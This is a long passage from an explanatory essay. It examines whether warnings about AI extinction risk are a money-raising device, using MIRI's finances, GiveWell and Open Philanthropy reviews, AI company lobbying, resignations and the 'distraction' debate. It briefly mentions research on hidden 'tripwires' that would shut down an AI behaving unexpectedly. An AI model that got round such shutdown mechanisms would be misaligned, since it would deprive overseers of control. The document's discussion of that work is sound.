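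The survey has considerable flaws. Only about 15 percent of the people invited took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. Publishing papers on machine learning also doesn't make anyone good at forecasting. The answers were inconsistent too. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or something similarly severe was 5 percent among respondents asked about AI advances in general, but 10 percent among those asked only about humans failing to control AI. The general question includes the narrower one, so its answer should be at least as high. Respondents also put the arrival of machines that can do every task better than humans at around 2047, but the automation of every occupation at around 2116, although the two descriptions are nearly the same. Grace's organization, AI Impacts, had also long had ties to MIRI, which matters by the standard that Evans recommends.

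Forecasters with good track records gave much lower figures. In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median "superforecaster", someone who had done unusually well at predicting world events, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent. The median expert on such risks put it at 3 percent. Months of discussion, with prizes for good arguments, hardly narrowed the gap. The superforecasters have no obvious stake in alarming anyone, which is a reason to take their estimate seriously. But they seem to have underestimated how fast AI was progressing, since they thought it very unlikely that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AIs did so that July.

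Even the lowest of these figures, 0.38 percent, or about one chance in 260, means roughly 30 million expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. A government that believed it would have good reason to spend money on the problem. The surveys therefore count heavily against Evans's suggestion that only a mugger's arithmetic makes unfriendly AI worth worrying about. They don't help in choosing a row in the table of costs, because nobody asked the respondents how much safer another million dollars for a particular charity would make the world.

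## What do the finances and the donors' own investigations show?

Evans wrote that fear of unfriendly AI had brought its advocates "a lucrative income stream", but he gave no figures, and he cited GiveWell's refusal to endorse them without giving GiveWell's reasons. Readers can check both points, because the Singularity Institute told GiveWell its income and staff pay, and Holden Karnofsky published his reasons for not recommending the institute. Four years later he published his reasons for changing his mind. Nearly all of this information comes from the institute or from people who later funded it, so it is better evidence about amounts than about motives.

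### A small charity

The institute asked for money from the beginning, including in *Creating Friendly AI*, but for a long time the sums were small. In February 2011 staff told Karnofsky that the institute spent about $500,000 a year and had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the past year. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, gave $250,000 of that, between a third and a half of the income. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000, the president Michael Vassar $60,000, the chief operating officer $50,000 and Anna Salamon $36,000. A programme for visiting fellows, most of whom got only room and board, cost about $15,000 a month. Together, these salaries and the programme made up roughly four-fifths of the spending.

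Yudkowsky's salary in 2011 was comfortable, but a good programmer could earn more at a large technology company nearby. American charities must list their highest salaries in public tax returns, so the institute's returns are the place to look for what it pays now.

| Period | Spending | Money coming in |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Budget of $541,080 | $631,794, though a theft cost the institute $118,803 |
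| Year to early 2011 | About $500,000 | $500,000 to $700,000, including $250,000 from Thiel |
| 2015 | $1.65 million | $1.6 million |
| 2019 to 2024 | $5.4 million to $7.7 million a year | Mostly large grants and gifts, with no public fundraiser after 2019 |
| 2025 | About $7.1 million | $3.4 million from the December fundraiser, including matching money |
| Early 2026 | About $8 million planned for the year | $12.9 million from two donors |

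### The 2011 interview

Karnofsky had already written for GiveWell (2010) that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed off discussion of them. But he didn't think the institute was a strong opportunity for a donor to do good.

When Karnofsky interviewed the staff the following February, they were working on many things. Vassar wanted to assemble a panel of experts to interpret research on subjects such as diet. Yudkowsky was turning his online essays into two books about rationality. Others were trying to get papers into academic conferences, partly for the prestige. The staff also listed "evangelism" as a main activity, by which they meant interesting more people in their work so they could one day recruit a team to build a Friendly AI.

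When they said they had no immediate plans for more funding, they meant "not yet". Vassar's panel needed money, they were thinking about better living and working quarters, and a real project to build a Friendly AI might cost several million dollars a year once they had the right people.

Karnofsky told the staff that he agreed with many of their most controversial views, including that unfriendly AI could end humanity, but he saw no sign that this particular team could do something about it. He wanted to see achievements that many people had attempted and few had managed, such as patents, commercial products or publications outside philosophy. The staff answered that they had often changed direction. Yudkowsky, for example, had been designing a programming language called Flare but dropped it after deciding it was the wrong problem. They were also wary of publishing anything that might help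 someone build an AGI. Karnofsky suggested that people with rare insight into AI ought to be able to sell something harmless along the way, such as speech recognition or translation software. They disagreed, and he said he would wait for results.

The staff's strongest example was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. By their account, he had spent several days in the San Francisco Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal of their ideas, found nobody, and became a donor. Karnofsky then discussed this with Tallinn. In their exchange, published by GiveWell (2011), Tallinn hoped for research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it began to behave unexpectedly. He conceded that the value of such tools was hard to judge because nobody knew how long it would be before anyone needed them, and Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his issue.

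### The refusal of 2012

In May 2012 Karnofsky explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. He objected to its argument and gave several reasons to doubt the organization.

The institute cited Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil as endorsers, but Karnofsky had watched both of them speak and thought they disagreed with it. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, which would be odd if he believed that AGI will be catastrophic by default. Karnofsky guessed that they gave because of the annual Singularity Summit, or to encourage interest in ambitious technology. If he was right, Evans's picture of rich men giving out of fear of unfriendly AI doesn't fit Thiel, the institute's biggest donor in those years.

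Karnofsky also complained that the institute avoided tests of its own ability. Its published goals were either trivial, like designing a new website, or vague, like publishing more papers. Yet its staff and supporters seemed to believe that they were unusually rational. He had read most of Yudkowsky's essays on rationality and enjoyed them, but he compared them to essays on what makes a good basketball player, which don't show that the writer can play. He thought this belief in their own rationality did harm, because when outsiders rejected the institute's arguments, supporters tended to decide that the outsiders reasoned badly and didn't re-examine the arguments. He also suspected the institute of choosing staff who already shared its assumptions.

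The staff seemed to spend little of their time on the theory of Friendly AI, which the institute existed to develop. The theft in 2009 had also cost it 22 percent of a year's budget. Karnofsky thought a loss that large in such a small organization pointed to a serious failure in hiring or financial controls, and he had seen no satisfactory public explanation.

Karnofsky concluded that withholding money was probably better for the institute's mission than giving it. He thought the institute's approach might increase the danger, but that the incentives alone would justify withholding, since losing support would press the staff to improve. He didn't want the institute to lose all its funding. He said donors who cared about preventing human extinction could put their money in a fund earmarked for that purpose and wait for a better organization. In the same post, he called preventing extinction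 a promising cause and said GiveWell would investigate it further.

He also said that he liked the staff's "sincere wish" to do whatever they could to help the world. He criticized almost everything else about the institute, so this is the best outside evidence on whether the staff believed what they told donors.

### The institute's replies

Luke Muehlhauser, who had recently become the institute's executive director, read a draft of the criticism before it was published. He told Karnofsky that he generally agreed with it. He said the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or wrong but nobody at the institute had answered them in clear writing.

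In a long public reply that summer, Muehlhauser admitted that the institute's leaders had often run it badly, that he and his colleagues had overestimated their own rationality, and that they had hardly tried to get endorsements. He said that a research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and enough able people who cared about the problem, and that until recently the institute had neither, so it had spent its early years building a community that could supply them. This plan is reasonable, but from outside, an institute following it looks just like one that exists to attract supporters. That explains why people like Carrico were suspicious.

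Muehlhauser argued against withholding money because improvements cost money and don't excite donors. The institute couldn't pass an outside audit, for instance, until it had paid a bookkeeper to put its accounts in order. He also wrote that if somebody started a more effective and equally flexible organization, the institute should probably close and try to send its donors there, although he thought reforming the existing one would be easier.

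He said of the theft that many charities keep such losses quiet because donors punish them for reporting, and that he knew of one that had lost more and told nobody. Yudkowsky added that the board had discussed this risk at the time and reported the theft anyway.

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky thanked Karnofsky for the "rare gift" of detailed criticism but addressed only the idea of building tools instead of agents. In the discussion of Muehlhauser's reply, Yudkowsky wrote that he had never claimed to be good at managing people. He suggested that anyone who doubted his ability to choose good mathematical problems should probably fund the Center for Applied Rationality instead. The institute was helping to set up this new center, so the suggestion was not entirely selfless, but it was hardly a sales pitch.

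Neither man could supply what Karnofsky most wanted, which was evidence that the institute's work made a catastrophe less likely.

### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

He was still critical the next year. At a meeting recorded in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he told Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky that he and his two advisers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, were often amazed at what the institute was doing and thought its strategy was bad.

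By September 2016, Karnofsky had gone from a skeptic about supporting work on the risks of advanced AI to an advocate of it, as he wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016). He gave a fuller account in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

He explained that in 2012 he had assumed any really important subject has a community of experts. Hardly any AI experts endorsed the institute's views, so he inferred that they had strong counterarguments and weren't bothering to state them. He guessed that they shared his objection, that future AIs would be tools rather than agents.

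Then he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on machine learning. They told him that their colleagues had no particular reason for dismissing the subject and were mostly uninterested in it or afraid of seeming unserious. The reception of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014 surprised him most. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and thought it made much the same case as the institute, only more clearly and carefully. He would have confidently predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it. But it got a lot of favourable attention, Stuart Russell agreed that aligning AI's values was a problem, and the critics didn't persuade Karnofsky. None of the AI researchers among them used his argument about tools. A conference on the subject in early 2015 convinced him that the hidden counterarguments he had imagined didn't exist.

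Progress in AI also changed his mind about tools. With reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, an agent might be easier to build than a tool. Deep learning also made it very hard to see how a system reached its answers, which the kind of tool he had in mind was supposed to show its user.

This is a good reason to stop treating the experts' silence as evidence against the danger. It is a weaker reason to believe in the danger, because the lack of a rebuttal shows little either way if nobody had thought hard about the question. Karnofsky concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise.

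Karnofsky was deciding how to give money away, not asking for it, and he based his change of mind largely on public events that other people could check. Someone who shares Evans's suspicions might still say that he simply came to agree with his friends. He had moved to the city where many of them lived, and he admitted that he became more inclined to trust the effective altruism movement's arguments as his opinion of it rose. The movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of the institute's supporters belonged to it.

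### A grant in spite of doubts

By then Karnofsky was running the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell and now operates as Coefficient Giving. Most of its money came from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2016 it gave the institute, which had been renamed MIRI, $500,000 for one year "despite our strong reservations" about its research.

Open Philanthropy had looked at that research closely. MIRI chose five papers and results it considered among its best from the previous eighteen months. Four technical advisers, including Amodei and Paul Christiano, reviewed the four written papers, as did seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a staff member, spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the research would make AI safer. The staff and advisers then met for a day to discuss it.

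The advisers thought the work was technically demanding but mostly unimpressive, with one clear exception. Taken together, it was about what they would expect from an intelligent graduate student working unsupervised for one to three years. They also agreed that the research was especially unlikely to be useful if transformative AI arrived within twenty years through deep learning. That judgment has held up well, since AI has since advanced through deep learning and MIRI now does only a little technical research on alignment.

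MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they would need much more discussion than they had time for. The reviewers were unimpressed, but since MIRI expected this either way, its correct prediction doesn't help a donor decide whether the research was good.

Because of the review, Open Philanthropy rejected a larger grant of about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It still gave $500,000, partly because hardly anybody was qualified to judge the work and the reviewers might be wrong. MIRI had also described the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when few others were paying attention, and the advisers thought it deserved some support for that. Another reason was that its staff had spent a lot of time on the review. Open Philanthropy said one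 could make a case for any figure between nothing and $1.5 million a year.

It also thought that MIRI was bad at publicity. It wrote that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, or afraid of being associated with MIRI if they worked on it. If the warning was a promotional device, it was putting off the people whose endorsement would have impressed donors most.

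For all these doubts, MIRI (2016) announced the money as its largest grant so far and its second-largest contribution of any kind. Larger grants followed:

- In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $3.75 million over three years, meaning to cover about half of MIRI's budget. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017), the main reason was a very positive review by one outstanding machine learning researcher of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. It had also made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a big one would look like an endorsement.
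- In 2019 it added $2,652,500 over two years. Open Philanthropy left the amount to a committee, which combined its members' separate judgments.

The advisers' opinions on balance still left Open Philanthropy skeptical of the research in 2017. It funded the work because it saw a "nontrivial chance" that the research would turn out to be extremely valuable. That chance is larger than the infinitesimal one Karnofsky had refused to pay for in 2012, but Open Philanthropy didn't say how large it was.

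MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists $15.9 million from Open Philanthropy by April 2026, more than twice the total of those three grants. Open Philanthropy is by far the largest contributor on the list and has given nearly ten times as much as the Thiel Foundation, which MIRI now lists among its past supporters.

### Is GiveWell still a witness for Evans?

Evans cited Karnofsky's judgment in his January 2015 essay, at about the time Karnofsky was changing his mind. Karnofsky later wrote that by early 2015 he felt the alignment problem was a real risk.

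Even the original refusal didn't support Evans's argument. Karnofsky had turned down one organization, and he had said both before and during the refusal that the danger deserved serious attention. He had also vouched for the staff's sincerity, which is hard to reconcile with an essay with "swindle" in its title.

GiveWell's judgment still supports a narrower claim, that giving to the Singularity Institute in 2012 was a poor use of money. Muehlhauser conceded much of the organizational criticism, and four years later Open Philanthropy's reviewers still had a low opinion of most of the research. The later grants don't refute this claim. They came from Open Philanthropy, not GiveWell, whose top recommendations are still global health charities. Open Philanthropy made them as much because of MIRI's past influence and the shortage of other groups as because of MIRI's results.

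Evans was also wrong to think that the money went mainly to the people who had raised the alarm. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* reported that MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, each had a budget of about $1 million a year when Elon Musk gave $10 million for research on the problem. Musk gave the money to a newer organization, the Future of Life Institute, to pass on to other researchers.

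### Six years without a fundraiser

For years MIRI regularly asked the public for donations. Soares (2015), writing as executive director, reported that its summer drive had raised $631,957 from 263 donors, a record at the time, and in December 2017 MIRI passed the last of its three fundraising targets (MIRI 2017). In 2016 Soares told Open Philanthropy that with a budget of $3 million to $4 million a year and two years' reserves, he would spend no additional time on fundraising. He said any money beyond that would go into prizes for solving open problems in AI safety.

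MIRI largely kept to this, though the budget it considered sufficient grew. It ran a fundraiser in 2019 and did not run another until December 2025. Large gifts in 2020 and 2021 let it spend between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year without one. Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, was among its biggest supporters and has given $5.4 million in all.

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and Yudkowsky called for a halt to AI development in *Time* in 2023. Public alarm about AI was greater than ever, but MIRI didn't use it to run a public fundraising appeal.

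MIRI (2024) announced that it had shifted from technical research to public communication and policy, and that it had reserves for about two years. In an online discussion of its next fundraiser, one MIRI employee, speaking personally, said that an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. The main product of MIRI's new approach was the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller in 2025. MIRI said it didn't expect any net income from the book, because producing and promoting it had cost far more than it had brought in.

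That December, MIRI (2025) again asked the public for donations, with a target of $6 million. It wanted two years' spending in reserve, which came to $16 million because it expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, and it expected to finish the year with $10 million. A grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn largely finances, would match the first $1.6 million.

The appeal fell well short of its target. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), about 350 donors gave $1.8 million, nearly a third of it on the last day of the year. Matching funds brought the total to $3.4 million. MIRI partly blamed a slump in cryptocurrencies, whose owners had given generously in good years. An anonymous donor then offered $2.9 million so that MIRI would reach its target, and shortly afterwards Moskovitz gave $10 million. MIRI said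 the new money had roughly tripled its reserves.

The warning did eventually bring in a lot of money, in the months after the book made it famous. But most of it came from one person, who had been the main source of Open Philanthropy's grants for a decade and didn't need a bestseller to frighten him into giving.

In the same online discussion, a reader dissatisfied with what MIRI told donors asked for a list of its outputs and budgets over several years, and asked which projects had succeeded and how MIRI could tell. Karnofsky had made nearly the same complaint in 2012. The employee answered candidly that MIRI mainly wanted donors who would pay for a variety of experiments, many of which would fail, without demanding a full justification of each, and that other donors would be right to give less.

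All these sums are tiny compared with what companies spend on building AI. By rough estimates, philanthropists spent over $100 million on AI safety worldwide in 2024. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent more than $200 billion on capital projects that year, which is well over a thousand times as much, and much of it went to data centres for AI. Anyone who could do AI safety research and mainly wanted money would have earned more at a company building AI. This doesn't rule out Evans's suspicion, though, because $100 million is enough to support a few hundred careers, and people also work for admiration.

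### Promotion or belief?

If the institute's leaders had mainly wanted money, they would have asked for as much as they could get whenever people were most willing to give, and they would have hidden embarrassing news. If they believed the warning, they would also have asked for money, because they would have thought it might save the world. But they would have passed up money that they couldn't use or that they thought would do harm, and they would have changed plans that weren't working. The table compares the main facts with both explanations.

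| What the institute did | If it mainly wanted money | If it believed the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for donations from 2001 on | Expected | Expected |
| Told GiveWell in 2011 that it had no immediate plans for more money | Surprising | Expected, if it couldn't yet use the money well |
| Reported the 2009 theft | Surprising | Fits, though honest people would do this whatever they thought about AI |
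| Declined to develop patents and commercial products | Surprising | Expected, since it feared spreading knowledge about building AGI |
| Ran no public fundraiser from 2020 until December 2025 | Surprising, especially in 2023 | Fits, since large donors had covered its costs |
| Turned from research to public warnings | Expected, since alarm attracts donors | Expected, if it thought the research would come too late |
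| Spent more on a book than the book earned | Expected, if publicity brings donations later | Expected |

Both explanations predict the appeals for money, the turn to public warnings and the book equally well, so these facts count for little either way. Critics tend to dwell on them because they are the most visible. The other four facts favour sincerity, although none is conclusive. The 2011 remark could have been a way of seeming trustworthy to a skeptical visitor. An organization with a few rich supporters doesn't need a public appeal, and might avoid one because strangers ask awkward questions. The refusal to publish or sell anything also spared the institute a test that it might have failed.

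Still, someone trying to get rich or build an empire would have had to pass up many opportunities to do so, and the simpler explanation is that these people meant what they said. Karnofsky came to the same view after years of arguing with them.

But the comparison leaves out the most plausible version of Evans's charge, that the advocates were sincere but biased. Sincere believers would handle money in much the same way whether or not they were biased. Bias would be more likely to show in a reluctance to set measurable goals, a habit of blaming disagreement on other people's poor reasoning, and a preference for colleagues who already agreed. Karnofsky reported all three in 2012, and Muehlhauser accepted part of the criticism. MIRI's willingness to open its research to Open Philanthropy's reviewers is evidence against bias. So is its decision to abandon most of that research after twenty years,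 since people who only wanted to protect a belief in their own importance would have found it easier to continue.

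## Do AI companies use the same warning to raise money and shape law?

MIRI's public appeals brought in a few million dollars in a good year. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars have given much the same warning. In May 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies joined prominent scientists in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Critics soon began to make the same criticism of the companies that Evans had made of the charities.

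The charge needs a different explanation when it is made against a company. The Singularity Institute needed donors to believe that AI was dangerous and that the institute could help. An AI company sells the thing it calls dangerous, so its warnings might frighten customers or persuade a government to stop it. Critics have suggested three ways a company could still gain. Warnings may advertise how powerful the product is, lead to rules that only rich companies can afford to follow, or distract people from the harm that AI is already doing.

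### Is the warning an advertisement?

Marc Andreessen co-founded a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) tried to explain why some people building AI also said that it might kill everyone. He quoted the mathematician John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer, who had agonized over his part in creating nuclear weapons: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." On this view, a warning lets engineers say how important their work is without sounding boastful.

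Critics renewed the accusation in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic because it and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." The post drew more than 115 million views. Within days, Richard Seymour argued in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who talk about extinction are claiming that their own work matters more than anything and deserves unprecedented investment. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026), the technology critic Paris Marx said that predictions of disaster bring press coverage and impress investors.

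Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, gives the most careful version of this argument in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. Serazio accepts that the danger may be real but says that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising", whatever the speaker intends. OpenAI and Anthropic were considering going public at valuations of about a trillion dollars, and investors would pay that much only for an extraordinarily powerful technology.

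Serazio's argument is hard to refute because it doesn't depend on anybody's intentions. It is also hard to test, because it treats a company as selling its product whether the company calls the product safe or deadly. But whether warnings help sales is a question of fact, and there is some evidence about it.

Part of the evidence comes from Serazio's own study of more than seventy recent commercials for AI. The themes he reports include efficiency and helping entrepreneurs, and his examples show AI organizing a book club and writing a child's fan letter. Judging by these ads, AI companies think customers want help with ordinary tasks.

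Investors might react to the warnings differently from customers, but there is suggestive evidence that the warnings may have made it harder to raise money. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argues that if the warnings were marketing, they were a "massive failure", because politicians were using them to call for pauses just when the companies needed rapid growth to justify their valuations. According to the Israeli business paper Globes (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that going public in 2026 would be inadvisable, mainly because of growing worries about safety, which postponed a share sale expected to raise at least $60 billion. Globes couldn't tell whether Coxon had caused the delay or had only prompted OpenAI to announce one it had already planned, and Anthropic went on preparing its own listing.

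The comparison with other industries also counts against the charge. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) notes that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of what they sold. It also cites a 2024 complaint by whistleblowers to the American financial regulator, which alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to keep its staff from telling regulators about safety risks. A company that thought alarm was good publicity would have had less reason to use such agreements.

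The warning is also older than the companies. Good wrote about an intelligence explosion in 1965, Yudkowsky was arguing about indifferent machines in 2000, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was already advising Karnofsky about MIRI in 2013, when Amodei had no AI company to promote. Companies can still exploit an old warning, and its age doesn't explain why they repeat it now.

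### What do resignations show?

People who lose money by warning about AI are hard to explain if the warnings are a way of making money. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 so he could talk freely about the dangers of AI. He was 75, so he probably gave up less than a younger researcher would have.

Coxon gave up more. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he sacrificed his Anthropic shares by leaving. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, staff must stay six months before they own any shares, and he resigned after four. He said he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. He still owns shares in OpenAI, so he would profit if talk of extinction made AI companies more valuable, but accusing the company of recklessness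 would be an unlikely way to raise its value.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to President Trump, still suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). The AI researcher Gary Marcus thinks Coxon's forecast is wrong, but in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) he complained that people were spreading lies about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic and calling him a Democratic operative without real evidence.

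Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research and has kept his job, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). It is harder to believe that Anthropic arranged this reply, because a company preparing to sell shares probably wouldn't have asked him to write it.

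These cases are much better evidence that the people who quit are sincere than that AI is dangerous. Coxon said he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals, but he worried about where competition would lead. Marcus thinks Coxon is well placed to report what people inside the companies believe, though those people could be wrong. The people who quit are also likely to be the most frightened, so they aren't a fair sample of the staff. There is also a good career in speaking out, with podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at campaign groups, according to Big Technology, which rejects the claim that the warnings are marketing.

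### Would regulation shut out rivals?

Andreessen's other explanation for the warnings was a pattern economists call "Baptists and bootleggers". When the United States banned alcohol in the 1920s, Baptists supported the ban because they thought drink was ruining the country, while bootleggers got rich selling it illegally. In his analogy, the Baptists are the people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from startups and from open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". He says it left the same banks much larger.

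Soon afterwards, Marc Andreessen said on a podcast that big companies wanted a "government-protected cartel". *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'* (Confino, 2023) reports that a spokesperson for his firm, a16z, declined to give examples when asked which companies he meant.

A new rule can help large AI companies by shutting out smaller rivals, but this depends on whom the rule covers. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a rule costs every AI company $20 million a year in lawyers, tests and paperwork. A company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1 percent of it and hardly notice, while a startup with revenue of $10 million would have to close. The rule would help the big company even though it has to pay too. But if lawmakers exempted every company with revenue below $500 million, the startup would pay nothing and the rule would help it slightly.

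In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill on catastrophic risk that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought it overlooked the risks of smaller models. OpenAI had also lobbied European officials in 2022 to keep its general-purpose systems out of the high-risk category in the AI Act. OpenAI seems to want a say in the rules, but not as many rules as possible.

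Anthropic can't use that defence, because it has supported some of the laws in question. On 14 October 2025 Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means an industry gaining control of the rules meant to restrain it. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks also blamed the company for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was hurting startups.

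Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei also rejected the charge. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn who had sat on the board of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, sided with Anthropic. A better defence is that most duties in the law California had adopted two weeks earlier, with Anthropic's support, fall only on developers with annual revenue of more than $500 million. That group includes Anthropic and its largest competitors but hardly any startups. The law could still favour Anthropic if it requires precautions that Anthropic already takes and its big rivals don't.

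Sacks made a sharper version of the argument in September 2026, after Amodei called on AI companies to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow the development of the most advanced systems, and Altman agreed. Sacks told them to "go ahead". In a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes and endorses, he argued that their two companies *were* the frontier and could slow down without a waiver of antitrust law, a government approval process, or evaluators such as METR, which he described as entangled with Anthropic's investors and staff. He added that they had commercial reasons to be careful, since customers want predictable products and a damaging cyberattack could expose them to huge lawsuits. If they refused, he would conclude that the call to slow down was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick.

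This is a good test in one respect, because passing it would be expensive. But a frightened company might fail it too. Suppose each of two companies would most like both to slow down, would accept both racing, and would hate to slow down while the other races. Then neither will slow down alone, although both want to, and each could sincerely ask for a rule that binds them both. They can't safely agree to slow down in private either, because a deal between two market leaders to hold back their products could break competition law. Lawsuits wouldn't help with extinction, because they make companies pay for harm after it happens, and nobody would be left to sue.

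People who dismiss the danger also have financial interests. Andreessen was on the board of Meta, which gives away AI models that a strict licensing system could have restricted. a16z's *The Precautionary Empire* describes the firm's policy and political programme, which the firm says it built to give startups a chance against established companies. In August 2025 the firm helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to spend on opposing strict AI regulation. Sacks was an investor before he became an official. Andreessen wrote that AI safety experts "are paid to be doomers" and that readers should treat their statements accordingly, a standard that applies equally to his own statements.

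He also wrote that questioning people's motives isn't enough, and argued that AI can't want anything, any more than a toaster can, because it is mathematics and code and isn't alive. That argument works against the claim that a machine could feel resentment, but not against the claim that it could have a goal in the sense that Yudkowsky's thermostat has one.

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) collects the reasons people give for not worrying about AI. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy separate "denialists", who think there is no danger, from "skeptics", who think there is some but doubt how much, and they decline to speculate about whether any skeptic has a hidden motive. They are less careful about their own side. They argue that safety research can't be a scheme to collect money because humanity would be better off if safety turned out to be easy and all the researchers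 lost their jobs. But the critics' point is that the researchers themselves would be out of work. The survey also sorts skeptics by their supposed mistakes, so it is more useful as a catalogue of arguments than as a judgment of them.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Andreessen complains that warnings lead to too much regulation, while critics on the left more often fear that they lead to too little. Swoboda and colleagues report that Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher prominent among these critics, sees talk of extinction as a diversion created by the same people who invest heavily in AI companies. Another AI researcher, Melanie Mitchell, said in 2024 that such talk "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". A 2023 editorial in *Nature* called for an end to talk of doomsday. "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive,"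 it said, in a passage that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and replies to. In September 2026 Marcus wrote that AI was already doing harm and that constant attention to "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" had made things worse.

Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* makes a related complaint, that the industry has set the terms of the debate for years. It cites the linguist Emily Bender, who objects that journalists treat insiders as the experts, whether they praise AI or fear it, and everyone else as skeptics.

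Swoboda and colleagues tried to state the distraction argument precisely enough to check. In their version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate the policy debate, allows companies to steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems instead of present ones. Together, these effects distract people from the harm AI does today.

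They found little support for any of this. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success explains that better than fear does. Politicians kept working on present harms. Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems in the same season that he vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk, and President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. The paper concedes there may be some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about bias may want developers to clean up their training data, which someone worried about extinction may consider a waste of effort.

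One of the seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The examples also show only that politicians acted on present harms, not how much more they would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

An experiment can make that comparison, at least for public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, most of them American and 1,500 British. One group read five headlines, with the opening lines of the articles, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about present harms such as bias, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*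 to keep the writing style the same across groups. The participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were, and how much they would matter. Hoes and Gilardi had registered their hypotheses before collecting data, which kept them from choosing the most interesting result afterwards.

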